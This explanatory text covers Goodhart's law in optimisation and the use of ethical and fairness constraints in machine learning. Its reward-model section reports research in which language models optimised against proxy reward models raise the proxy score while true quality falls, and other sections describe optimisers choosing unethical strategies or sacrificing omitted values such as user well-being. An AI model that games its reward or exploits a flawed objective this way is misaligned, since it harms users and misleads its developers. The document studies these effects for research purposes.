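Now suppose the machine that reads the answer sheets misreads one in 1,000, whatever the applicant's ability, and adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000 points to each of those scores. The table shows the average ability of the applicant with the highest score.

| Number of applicants | Normal errors only | With rare misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
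| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 10 applicants, there is a 1% chance that the machine misreads at least one sheet. With 10,000, it misreads about ten, and the winner is whoever gained the most extra points from a misreading, so the company's choice is about as good as a random one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how heavy the tail of its error distribution is. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, where a value more than five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million cases.

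In one of their examples, the goal is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and the error has an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's. If the average error is 0.2, selecting cases with a proxy above 1 raises the average goal from 0.5 to 0.81. Raising the cut-off further does not change the average goal.

If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the average goal value of the selected cases first rises as the cut-off increases, then falls back to what random choice would give. A case with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the score tends to exceed the cut-off. Among the top candidates, a higher score therefore tends to indicate a lower goal value.

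El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that if a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Both figures assume that the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and that the goal has an upper limit. In another of their examples, where the goal also had a power-law distribution, the damage began only at about the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the top. Correlation alone therefore doesn't show how hard people can safely optimise a proxy.

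Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as the cut-off rises.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, but the proxy says less and less about which top case is better | Normal goal and error |
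| Weak | It stays below some limit short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | It falls towards its minimum | Light-tailed goal, with heavy-tailed errors that are larger when the goal is low |

The meanings of "weak" and "strong" have changed slightly. In the 2024 paper, "weak" meant that further optimisation was useless and "strong" meant that it was harmful. The misread answer sheets are an example of strong Goodhart in the 2024 sense, because ability falls from 1.6 to 0, but of weak Goodhart in the 2025 sense, because ability falls only to the average.

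Strong Goodhart in the newer sense requires the error to depend on the goal. For example, weaker applicants may be more likely to cheat, and the weakest may cheat the most. In the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, the selected applicants would eventually be worse than applicants chosen at random as the cut-off rises. A lighter tail even speeds up the decline. With one tail setting, each doubling of the cut-off eventually reduces the expected goal to a quarter of its previous value, and with a lighter tail, to an eighth.

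Checking the average size of the errors wouldn't rule this out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but optimising the proxy makes the goal worse without limit because the errors have heavier tails where the goal is worse.

Nobody has shown which tails are typical of real proxies, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users creates heavy tails. They simulated a recommender whose designers underestimated how much past content influences what users want. Across 100,000 settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting that scored best on it achieved less than 2% of the best possible goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

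### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can also measure one part of the goal perfectly and leave out the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people want more of each of several attributes, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing indefinitely. People give a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world to make that objective as high as possible.

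Suppose a social media platform has two such attributes, engagement e and users' well-being w, and its overall value is e + w. Users have limited time and attention, so more engagement leaves less room for well-being:

$$w \leq 10 - \frac{e^2}{20}$$

The machine's objective is engagement alone.

| Engagement | Well-being | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 |
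| 30 | −35 | −5 |
| 40 | −70 | −30 |

The first 10 units of engagement reduce well-being by 5 units, which is worthwhile. The next 10 reduce it by 15 units, and the 10 after that by 25. Because the objective measures only engagement, the system pursues all three increases and leaves the platform far worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete proxy leads to this result under two conditions. First, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, which can happen if each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The machine would stop at the best point if well-being on the platform could never drop below 5, but if well-being can fall without limit, the overall value can too.

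In one example, a recommender affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the recommender optimised a proxy made up of only two of these, the overall value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever pair was used.

The theorem concerns machines that select actions. A recommender that ranks posts by predicted clicks can use up people's attention, which a model that only predicts clicks from old records can't do. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises until it reaches the limit of what resources allow, but real platforms may be well short of that. In the social media experiment that Northwestern University reported, for example, ranking toxic posts lower did not reduce people's enjoyment.

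Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are ways to avoid the loss. One is to make the machine keep every omitted attribute constant. In the platform example, if engagement started at 0 and well-being had to stay at its starting value of 5, engagement could rise to at most 10. Overall value would then rise from 5 to 15. However, this requires protecting a large set of attributes without having a list of them, which they acknowledge is difficult.

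Another remedy is to update the objective regularly. In general this doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the machine might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in engagement before anyone could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. But if the machine wastes no resources, people can guarantee an improvement by including in the objective the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. On the platform, when engagement is at e, an extra unit reduces well-being by e/10 units, so engagement is worth increasing until it reaches 10. People then have to change the objective or stop the machine, and the machine must change the world slowly enough for them to do so.

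Combining both methods gives the strongest guarantee. The machine trades off only the attributes that give the most and the least value for their resources, and keeps everything else constant. People then choose new attributes and repeat the process, which eventually leads to the best possible state. To choose the attributes, people must know how much they value a little more of each one, and for something like community well-being, working that out is a large part of the original problem.

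### Why the most profitable strategy may be unethical

A company that uses AI to set insurance prices can choose from a vast number of pricing strategies, a few of which may exploit customers who don't shop around. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) argue that an AI maximising risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy unless its objective accounts for the risk of doing so.

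They measure the effect with an odds ratio. Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical and p the probability that the chosen one is:

$$\Upsilon = \frac{p}{1-p} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 5% of strategies are unethical, a random choice has odds of 1 to 19 of being unethical. An odds ratio of 10 raises those odds to 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 35%. If a regulator reduced the share of unethical strategies to 1%, the probability would still be about 9%.

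The ratio is above 1 because the AI's estimates leave out penalties a company might face later, such as fines and boycotts. The model assumes that ethical and unethical strategies would be equally profitable on average if the estimates included these penalties. Without them, unethical strategies look more profitable than they are, and their estimated returns may also vary more.

The 2019 preprint of the paper reports a simulation of 10,000 strategies, 10% of which were unethical. The table shows how often the strategy with the highest return was unethical.

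| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal returns | Fatter-tailed returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Spread 20% larger | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

The best of 9,000 normal returns averages about 3.8, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. An advantage of 0.5 nearly closes this gap, though it is small compared with the differences between individual strategies. With normal returns, any such advantage makes the probability of an unethical choice approach 100% as the number of strategies grows.

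Fat-tailed returns reduce the effect. If a few strategies have enormous returns, the best one usually beats the rest by a wide margin, so a small advantage seldom changes which strategy wins. This is consistent with the results on heavy-tailed errors, because the two models make different assumptions about the tails. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, only the error can have a heavy tail, so extreme scores are mostly error. In Beale and colleagues' model, ethical and unethical returns have tails of the same shape, so most extreme returns come from ethical strategies, which are more numerous.

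The principle depends on several assumptions that may not hold. Similar strategies tend to have similar returns, so 10,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones, as Beale and colleagues acknowledge. Unethical strategies may also be less profitable even before any penalty, perhaps because customers who feel cheated don't return, and the odds ratio could then be below 1. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in any real market.

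Beale and colleagues call a strategy "unethical" if it risks a later penalty from stakeholders. This makes sense for a company managing its risks, but it is a poor definition of ethics. It makes using software that overlooks sick patients ethical if nobody will ever find out, and employing an unpopular minority unethical if a boycott might follow.

The mathematics also holds for a better definition, as long as the harmful strategies have higher or more variable estimated returns. The reason to expect such returns was that the estimates omitted penalties, so if nobody will punish a harm, one needs separate evidence that it is profitable.

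Beale and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use the principle to find unethical strategies. If these strategies tend to have high estimated returns, a regulator can find more of them by inspecting the top of the ranking than by taking a random sample. In the simulation with normal returns and both advantages, 39% of the top 200 strategies were unethical, compared with 10% of all strategies.

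### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimise a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Any harm from over-optimisation appears in this second step.

Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

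One method was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

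Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and, by this formula, returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

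The simplest explanation, that the proxy's error is normal and independent of the goal, can't account for the fall in the gold score, which would then have kept rising, as applicants' ability did. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have another distribution or that a mechanism besides regressional Goodhart is involved. But the gold model only imitates human judgement, so the experiment doesn't show exactly when people would have noticed the decline.

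Later work has tried to predict how much optimisation a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model, newer proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In this formula, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks over-optimising. This threshold rises slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports an improvement only about 41% larger. The formula fitted the measurements closely, although the theory behind it assumes that the true quality of answers is normally distributed.

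Developers can also collect new human feedback as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research by Wolf and colleagues in which this slowed over-optimisation, but each round of retraining brought a smaller improvement than the last.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is not enough to predict how well it will work as an optimisation target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that measure this accuracy separately from the performance of the language model trained with the reward model. A fixed set contains ordinary answers, whereas optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates.

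### Stopping early and choosing less greedily

If too much optimisation does damage, an obvious remedy is to optimise less. Builders of predictors already do this by checking the error on held-out cases during training and stopping when it begins to rise, even if the training error is still falling. This *early stopping* works well against overfitting because the held-out labels show roughly when performance on the goal starts to get worse, but it can't correct a biased label.

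Knowing when to stop is harder when nobody can measure the goal during optimisation. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in programs that choose actions in small simulated worlds, such as a grid with rewards in some squares. They gave each program a proxy that differed from the true reward and optimised it progressively harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

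The explanation is geometrical. Suppose the goal is to go as far north as possible, but a walker follows a proxy that rewards going north-east. At first, each step serves both. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs east-south-east. Walking along it still earns some reward, but each step now leads south, away from the goal. In the simulated worlds, the limits on what a program can do act like this wall.

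Karwowski and colleagues prove that a program can avoid such a fall if its builders know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal. The program should stop when the proxy's rate of improvement drops below the sine of that angle times the highest possible rate. For the walker, the angle is 45°, so the limit is 71% of the highest possible rate. Along the wall, progress to the north-east drops to 38% of its earlier rate, so the walker stops in time.

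The rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it is very cautious. Because the true goal might have been due east, the rule would also stop the walker at a wall running north-north-west, where continuing would have helped. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. If builders underestimate the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

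Gao and colleagues tested a milder method, a penalty on moving too far from the original language model. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not improve that score for a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Another way to optimise less is to choose at random among the top cases. In the example of the faulty answer-sheet reader, about ten of the top 100 of 10,000 applicants have misread sheets. If the company picks at random from those 100, the average ability of the person chosen is about 1.7, compared with 0 if it always takes the highest score. But if the reader works properly, random choice lowers the average from 2.7 to 1.9. Whether random choice is worthwhile depends on how likely enormous errors are, which the company may not know.

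*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should set a limit beforehand on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. A trained model always falls somewhat short of its objective, because its structure is limited, its data are finite and training stops before it finds the best weights. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developers want. The paper's reason for a limit is that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation will turn these gaps into serious harm.

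The argument is a reasonable case for caution, but the claim that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimisation goes beyond the evidence. The mathematical results show that whether it occurs depends on tails nobody has measured, and most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no fall. The turning point can also sometimes be predicted. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. They could do this because they had a gold model. Developers who want to make such predictions about human preferences would need to keep collecting human judgements.

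## Ethical constraints inside the optimisation

An *ethical constraint* is a condition that a model must meet while training minimises its loss. It is more selective than stopping early, which holds back the whole optimisation, including the useful part. For example, a bank might decide that its model of loan repayment must treat men and women similarly, and look for the most accurate model that does. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, call such conditions values-driven constraints and say that fairness is a particularly common one. Most of the research concerns fairness between groups, but builders can use the same method for any harm they can measure.

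### Turning a value into a limit

Suppose the bank compares the shares of men and women whose applications a model approves, and allows a gap of at most ten percentage points. If err(h) is the error rate of model h, G(h) is the gap and c is the limit, the computer has to solve

$$\min_{h} \; \text{err}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(h) \leq c$$

Ordinary training minimises a single number, so the limit has to become a penalty with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

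$$L(h, \lambda) = \text{err}(h) + \lambda\,\big(G(h) - c\big)$$

Suppose the bank has three models to choose from.

| Model | Error | Gap in approvals | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 points | 10 + 10λ |
| B | 11% | 8 points | 11 − 2λ |
| C | 14% | 2 points | 14 − 8λ |

When λ is zero, model A has the lowest total but breaks the limit, so the method raises λ. Once λ passes 1/12, model B has the lowest total and meets the limit. If λ went above 1/2, model C would be chosen and another three points of accuracy would be lost unnecessarily. The method prevents this by lowering λ whenever the chosen model does better than the limit requires. The bank only has to choose the limit, which is much easier to discuss than a weight.

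*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a general algorithm, described as a game between two players. One player picks the model with the lowest sum of error and current penalties, and the other increases the penalties for whichever limits that model breaks. Over many rounds, the average of the chosen models approaches the best solution.

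An average of models picks one of them at random for each applicant. If the bank used model A for one applicant in six and model B for the rest, the gap would be exactly ten points and the error 10.8%, slightly lower than with model B alone. But two identical applicants could get different answers by chance, and the rejected one might reasonably resent that. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a way to find a single model, though that model may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit.

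The algorithm works with almost any classifier because it only changes the loss assigned to each answer in training. Suppose half of the applicants are men, and the current penalty adds 0.1 to the loss for approving a man and subtracts 0.1 from the loss for approving a woman. If a man will repay with probability q, approving him has an expected loss of 1 − q + 0.1 and rejecting him has an expected loss of q. Approval therefore has the lower expected loss when q is above 55% for a man, or above 45% for a woman. A model that receives each applicant's sex will apply these different thresholds to men and women, while a model that doesn't has to rely on other features associated with sex.

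The bank's limit is a version of *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates. Agarwal and colleagues mention two known flaws in it. A model could meet the requirement while choosing carefully among men and at random among women, and even a model that made no mistakes would violate it if men and women repay at different rates. *Equalised odds* avoids both problems by requiring equal error rates. The model must approve the same share of men as of women among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default.

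The researchers tested both definitions on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 people each. The tasks included predicting who would reoffend and who would pass the American bar exam. Almost all the methods they compared removed much or all of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, although errors rose more noticeably on Dutch census data. Their own method generally matched or beat the others.

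The limits hold less precisely for small groups. For most kinds of classifier, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a group with a hundredth as many cases has ten times the uncertainty.

### Testing the limit on new cases

A model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new cases, just as it can overfit. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a family of algorithms with a built-in check. They call these algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm a must satisfy

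$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \leq 0\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

D is the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and g measures the harm, with values above zero when the model breaks the limit. The user chooses δ, the acceptable chance of failure, which is often 5%. At that setting, builders who ran the algorithm on 100 fresh data sets should expect at most about five models that break the limit. Each of those models could harm a large share of the people it scores, because δ doesn't limit the share of people harmed.

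The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses the first to select a *candidate*, an accurate model that seems likely to meet the limit. It then runs a *safety test* on the second part, using standard statistics to work out how large the harm could plausibly be. If that figure is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose a university wants the average error in its grade predictions to differ by at most 0.05 points between men and women. The candidate has a difference of 0.02 in the safety data. If the standard error is 0.01, the true difference is probably below 0.04, and the candidate passes. If the standard error is 0.03, the true difference could be as high as 0.08, so the algorithm returns no solution. The university would need about nine times as much safety data to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

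Returning no solution is useful when there are too few data or when the user has asked for something impossible. But an algorithm that never returned a model would also satisfy the formula, so users need to know how often it does return one. If the algorithm returns no solution, the university still has to select its students, and its existing method may be less fair than the model that the algorithm rejected.

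Thomas and colleagues tested the method on data from 43,303 students in Brazil, using scores on nine entrance exams to predict grades in the first three semesters. Three standard methods, including a neural network, predicted men's grades too high and women's too low. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' own summary, puts the difference at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. With a limit of 0.05 and a δ of 5%, both versions of the Seldonian algorithm met the limit and never returned "no solution found".

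In a second experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0. The researchers repeated the test with five fairness limits. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, a later rerun by the same group, lists these limits.

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | One sex's rate of positive predictions is at least 80% of the other's |
| Demographic parity | Rates of positive predictions differ by at most 20 points |
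| Equal opportunity | Shares of good students missed differ by at most 20 points |
| Predictive equality | Shares of weaker students wrongly predicted to do well differ by at most 20 points |
| Equalised odds | The differences in the two error rates add up to at most 35 points |

In 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five limits, with little loss of accuracy. Two other fairness methods, including Fairlearn, the software based on Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, each broke at least one limit. In the rerun, a newer version of Fairlearn was nearly as accurate as possible with almost any amount of data, but it still usually broke the disparate impact limit. The Seldonian method needed the most data to return a model and reach its best accuracy.

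This is good evidence that a separate safety test works, although both comparisons come from the people who developed the method. The limits are quite loose. A model that missed 30% of the good female students and 10% of the good male students would pass the equal opportunity test. *Tutorial E* explains that any method can select the candidate, as long as it doesn't use the safety data, so builders could combine the two approaches by selecting the candidate with Fairlearn and keeping the safety test.

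Constraints can cover harms other than unfairness. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, Thomas and colleagues compared a Seldonian algorithm with a standard one whose objective included a penalty for low blood sugar. The standard algorithm still often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Neither algorithm was meant for real patients.

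Builders can lose the guarantee by running the safety test too often. If they test 20 unacceptable models, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify only the models it produces and can't regulate a model someone else trained. This is a serious limitation for hospitals and courts, which often buy their software.

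### COMPAS and conflicting definitions of fairness

A system can't satisfy conditions that contradict each other, even with unlimited data. The best-known example is COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The scores were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but the errors differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants had received a high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

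Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both claims were true and that the first follows from the second. For any yes-or-no rating,

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1 - FNR)$$

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend but are rated high-risk, out of all those who don't reoffend. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not rated high-risk. Precision (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and the base rate (p) is the share of the whole group who reoffend. If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

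The table shows two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Other people rated high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

A court could make the false-positive rates equal by rating another 160 harmless people in group 2 as high-risk. But precision in that group would fall to 39%, and a judge would have to interpret a high-risk rating differently for each group.

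In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the share of reoffenders missed were the same for both groups, the formula gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who don't. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate.

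The reason is fairly simple. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Then

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to judges' estimates as well as software.

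Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) note that this theorem has led researchers and practitioners to focus on trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. But the conflict may be small in practice. If the base rates were 33% and 30% instead of 50% and 30%, the false-positive rates in the example would be about 20% and 17%, so a court that allowed a gap of five points would face no conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, but people have to decide how close an approximation is acceptable.

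The base rates are also uncertain. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in preparing the data had inflated the share of defendants who reoffended within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova prepared her data in the same way, so her base rates are probably too high. The mistake had little effect on the false-positive rates, because these depend only on people who didn't reoffend. More fundamentally, the data record arrests rather than crimes. Part of the difference in base rates may therefore be label bias, and a model with equal error rates for arrests could still have unequal error rates for crime.

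Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one condition over the others. The choice should probably depend on what happens to people with high scores. If a court jails them, a false positive can take away a harmless person's freedom, so there is a strong case for limiting the difference in false-positive rates. Chouldechova points out that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive then means that someone gets help they don't need, which seems less harmful than failing to help someone who does need it.

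### When a constraint hurts the people it should protect

A fairness condition restricts a model's decisions at one moment without accounting for their later effects. Suppose a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points, and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan therefore improves a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

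In a disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance, 30 have a 50% chance and 20 have a 30% chance. The table shows what happens if the bank has to lend to more of them, starting with those most likely to repay.

| Loans to the group | Average effect on the last borrowers added | Total change in credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +35 | +700 |
| 50 | +5 | +850 |
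| 80 | −25 | +100 |

The bank would choose to lend to 20 of the group's 100 members. A rule that raised this to 50 would help the group. But if the bank lends to 80% of another group and has to match that rate, the last 30 borrowers will lose an average of 25 points each, and the group as a whole will gain much less than it would have without the rule.

Demographic parity may still be a good rule if the bank's forecasts are wrong. If the 30 people with a forecast of 50% really had a 75% chance of repaying, they would gain 12.5 points each, and lending to all 80 would be the best option in the table. A credit score also doesn't measure everything a loan does for someone, such as paying for a car to get to work. To know whether the rule helps, the bank has to estimate how loans affect borrowers, which the fairness condition doesn't require.

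An equality condition can also do harm, because a model can meet it by making one group worse off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Suppose a cancer test finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 of every 100 in another. If no better test exists for the second group, a clinic can achieve equal detection only by missing another 20 of every 100 cancers in the first, which helps nobody in the second.

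Levelling down is different from sharing a limited resource. If a hospital programme has a fixed number of places, a place taken from a healthier patient can go to a sicker one, and equality may justify the healthier patient's loss. The cancer test has no such limit. In cases like this, a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers, is better than a limit on the gap between groups, because making the first group's results worse doesn't help to meet the minimum. Group DRO, the training method that improves the results of the worst-off group, has the same advantage. If the second group can't reach the minimum, the clinic should look for a better test or more data.

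Fairness conditions can have drawbacks even with perfect information. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) studied the best possible decisions under such conditions, assuming unlimited data. Suppose a court has perfectly calibrated risk scores, and equalising the false-positive rates requires it to jail people from group 1 above a 60% risk and people from group 2 above a 40% risk. It will then release someone from group 1 with a 55% risk and jail someone from group 2 with a 45% risk. Reversing 100 such pairs of decisions would leave the number of people in jail unchanged and prevent about ten offences. People may reasonably accept those offences in exchange for equal error rates, but they should know that they are making this trade-off.

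### Equally accurate models

An ethical constraint often reduces accuracy less than these examples suggest, because a data set usually supports many models with nearly the same accuracy, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. Suppose a bank tests several models on 10,000 past loans and they are all about 85% accurate. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, so the bank has little reason to prefer a model that scores 85.2% to one that scores 84.9%. If the approval rates of men and women differ by 18 points under the first model and 9 under the second, the bank can halve the gap by choosing the second, with almost no loss of accuracy.

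The results on real data mostly support this. On Agarwal and colleagues' four data sets, error rates varied much less between models than disparities did. The New York bail simulation kept nearly all of its reduction in crime under racial limits. However, researchers chose these data sets partly because they were available, and the Dutch census results show that the loss in accuracy isn't always small.

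Multiplicity matters in American discrimination law because a rejected applicant can challenge a lender's model by showing that another model would serve the lender's goals equally well with a smaller disparity. A lender that has never looked for such a model may therefore be taking a legal risk.

When a bank compares many models and picks the one that looks fairest, that model's measured gap tends to understate its true gap. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the bank measures each gap with an independent standard error of 3 points, the smallest measured gap will typically be about 2.5 points. The bank should measure the chosen model's gap again on data it didn't use to make the choice, as in the Seldonian safety test.

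### Values in the predictor or in the decision

A rival view is that builders should make forecasts as accurate as possible, and that the people who use them should put their values only into the decision rule. The bank would forecast each applicant's chance of repaying without any fairness constraint, then decide how much extra risk to accept in order to lend to more women.

This separation allows the same forecasts to serve several purposes, and an organisation can change its rule without retraining the model. Other people can also see the rule and argue about it. If training instead lowers the predicted risk for a disadvantaged group, it hides information that an agency would need to offer that group help. In the bail simulation, the researchers kept prediction separate from the decision rule, leaving the crime forecasts unchanged and applying the racial limits when choosing whom to release.

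In simple cases, the two approaches lead to the same decisions. The penalty of 0.1 in the earlier example had the same effect as approving men with more than a 55% chance of repaying and women with more than a 45% chance. A bank with accurate forecasts could have set those thresholds directly.

Adjusting a finished model's predictions to meet a limit requires knowing and using each applicant's sex at the time of the decision, which discrimination law may forbid. Constrained training can meet the limit using group membership only for the training cases. Agarwal and colleagues add that adjusting a finished model's predictions doesn't always give the most accurate model that meets the limit.

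The rival view also depends on a good label. A hospital that checked only the decision rule for value judgements would have had no reason to suspect the health-care algorithm, because its cost forecasts were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. The remedy was a better label rather than a constraint or separate thresholds.

When the label is good and the decision-maker is allowed to use group membership, it seems better to keep values in the decision rule, mainly because people can see what they are choosing. Constraints in training are more useful when the decision-maker can't use group membership, or when a company sells a model to thousands of customers who won't adjust their own decision rules.

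### A constraint is another proxy

A limit on a measured gap is a proxy for a value, so it can fail in the same ways as any other proxy. Laufer and colleagues warn that builders may leave out a value or translate it incorrectly into a constraint. The grade-prediction experiment, for example, limited differences between men and women but provided no protection for students from poor families.

A model can satisfy separate limits on differences in treatment by sex and by race while still treating people very differently depending on the combination of the two. Suppose equal numbers of people in four groups apply for loans.

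| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 70% | 30% |
| Black applicants approved | 30% | 70% |

If the approval rate is 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, there is no gap by sex or by race to correct, but rates can still differ between combinations such as Black women and white women. Builders can add a limit for each combination, as Agarwal and colleagues did in one test with four groups defined by sex and race. However, ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and many of those groups will be too small to measure reliably.

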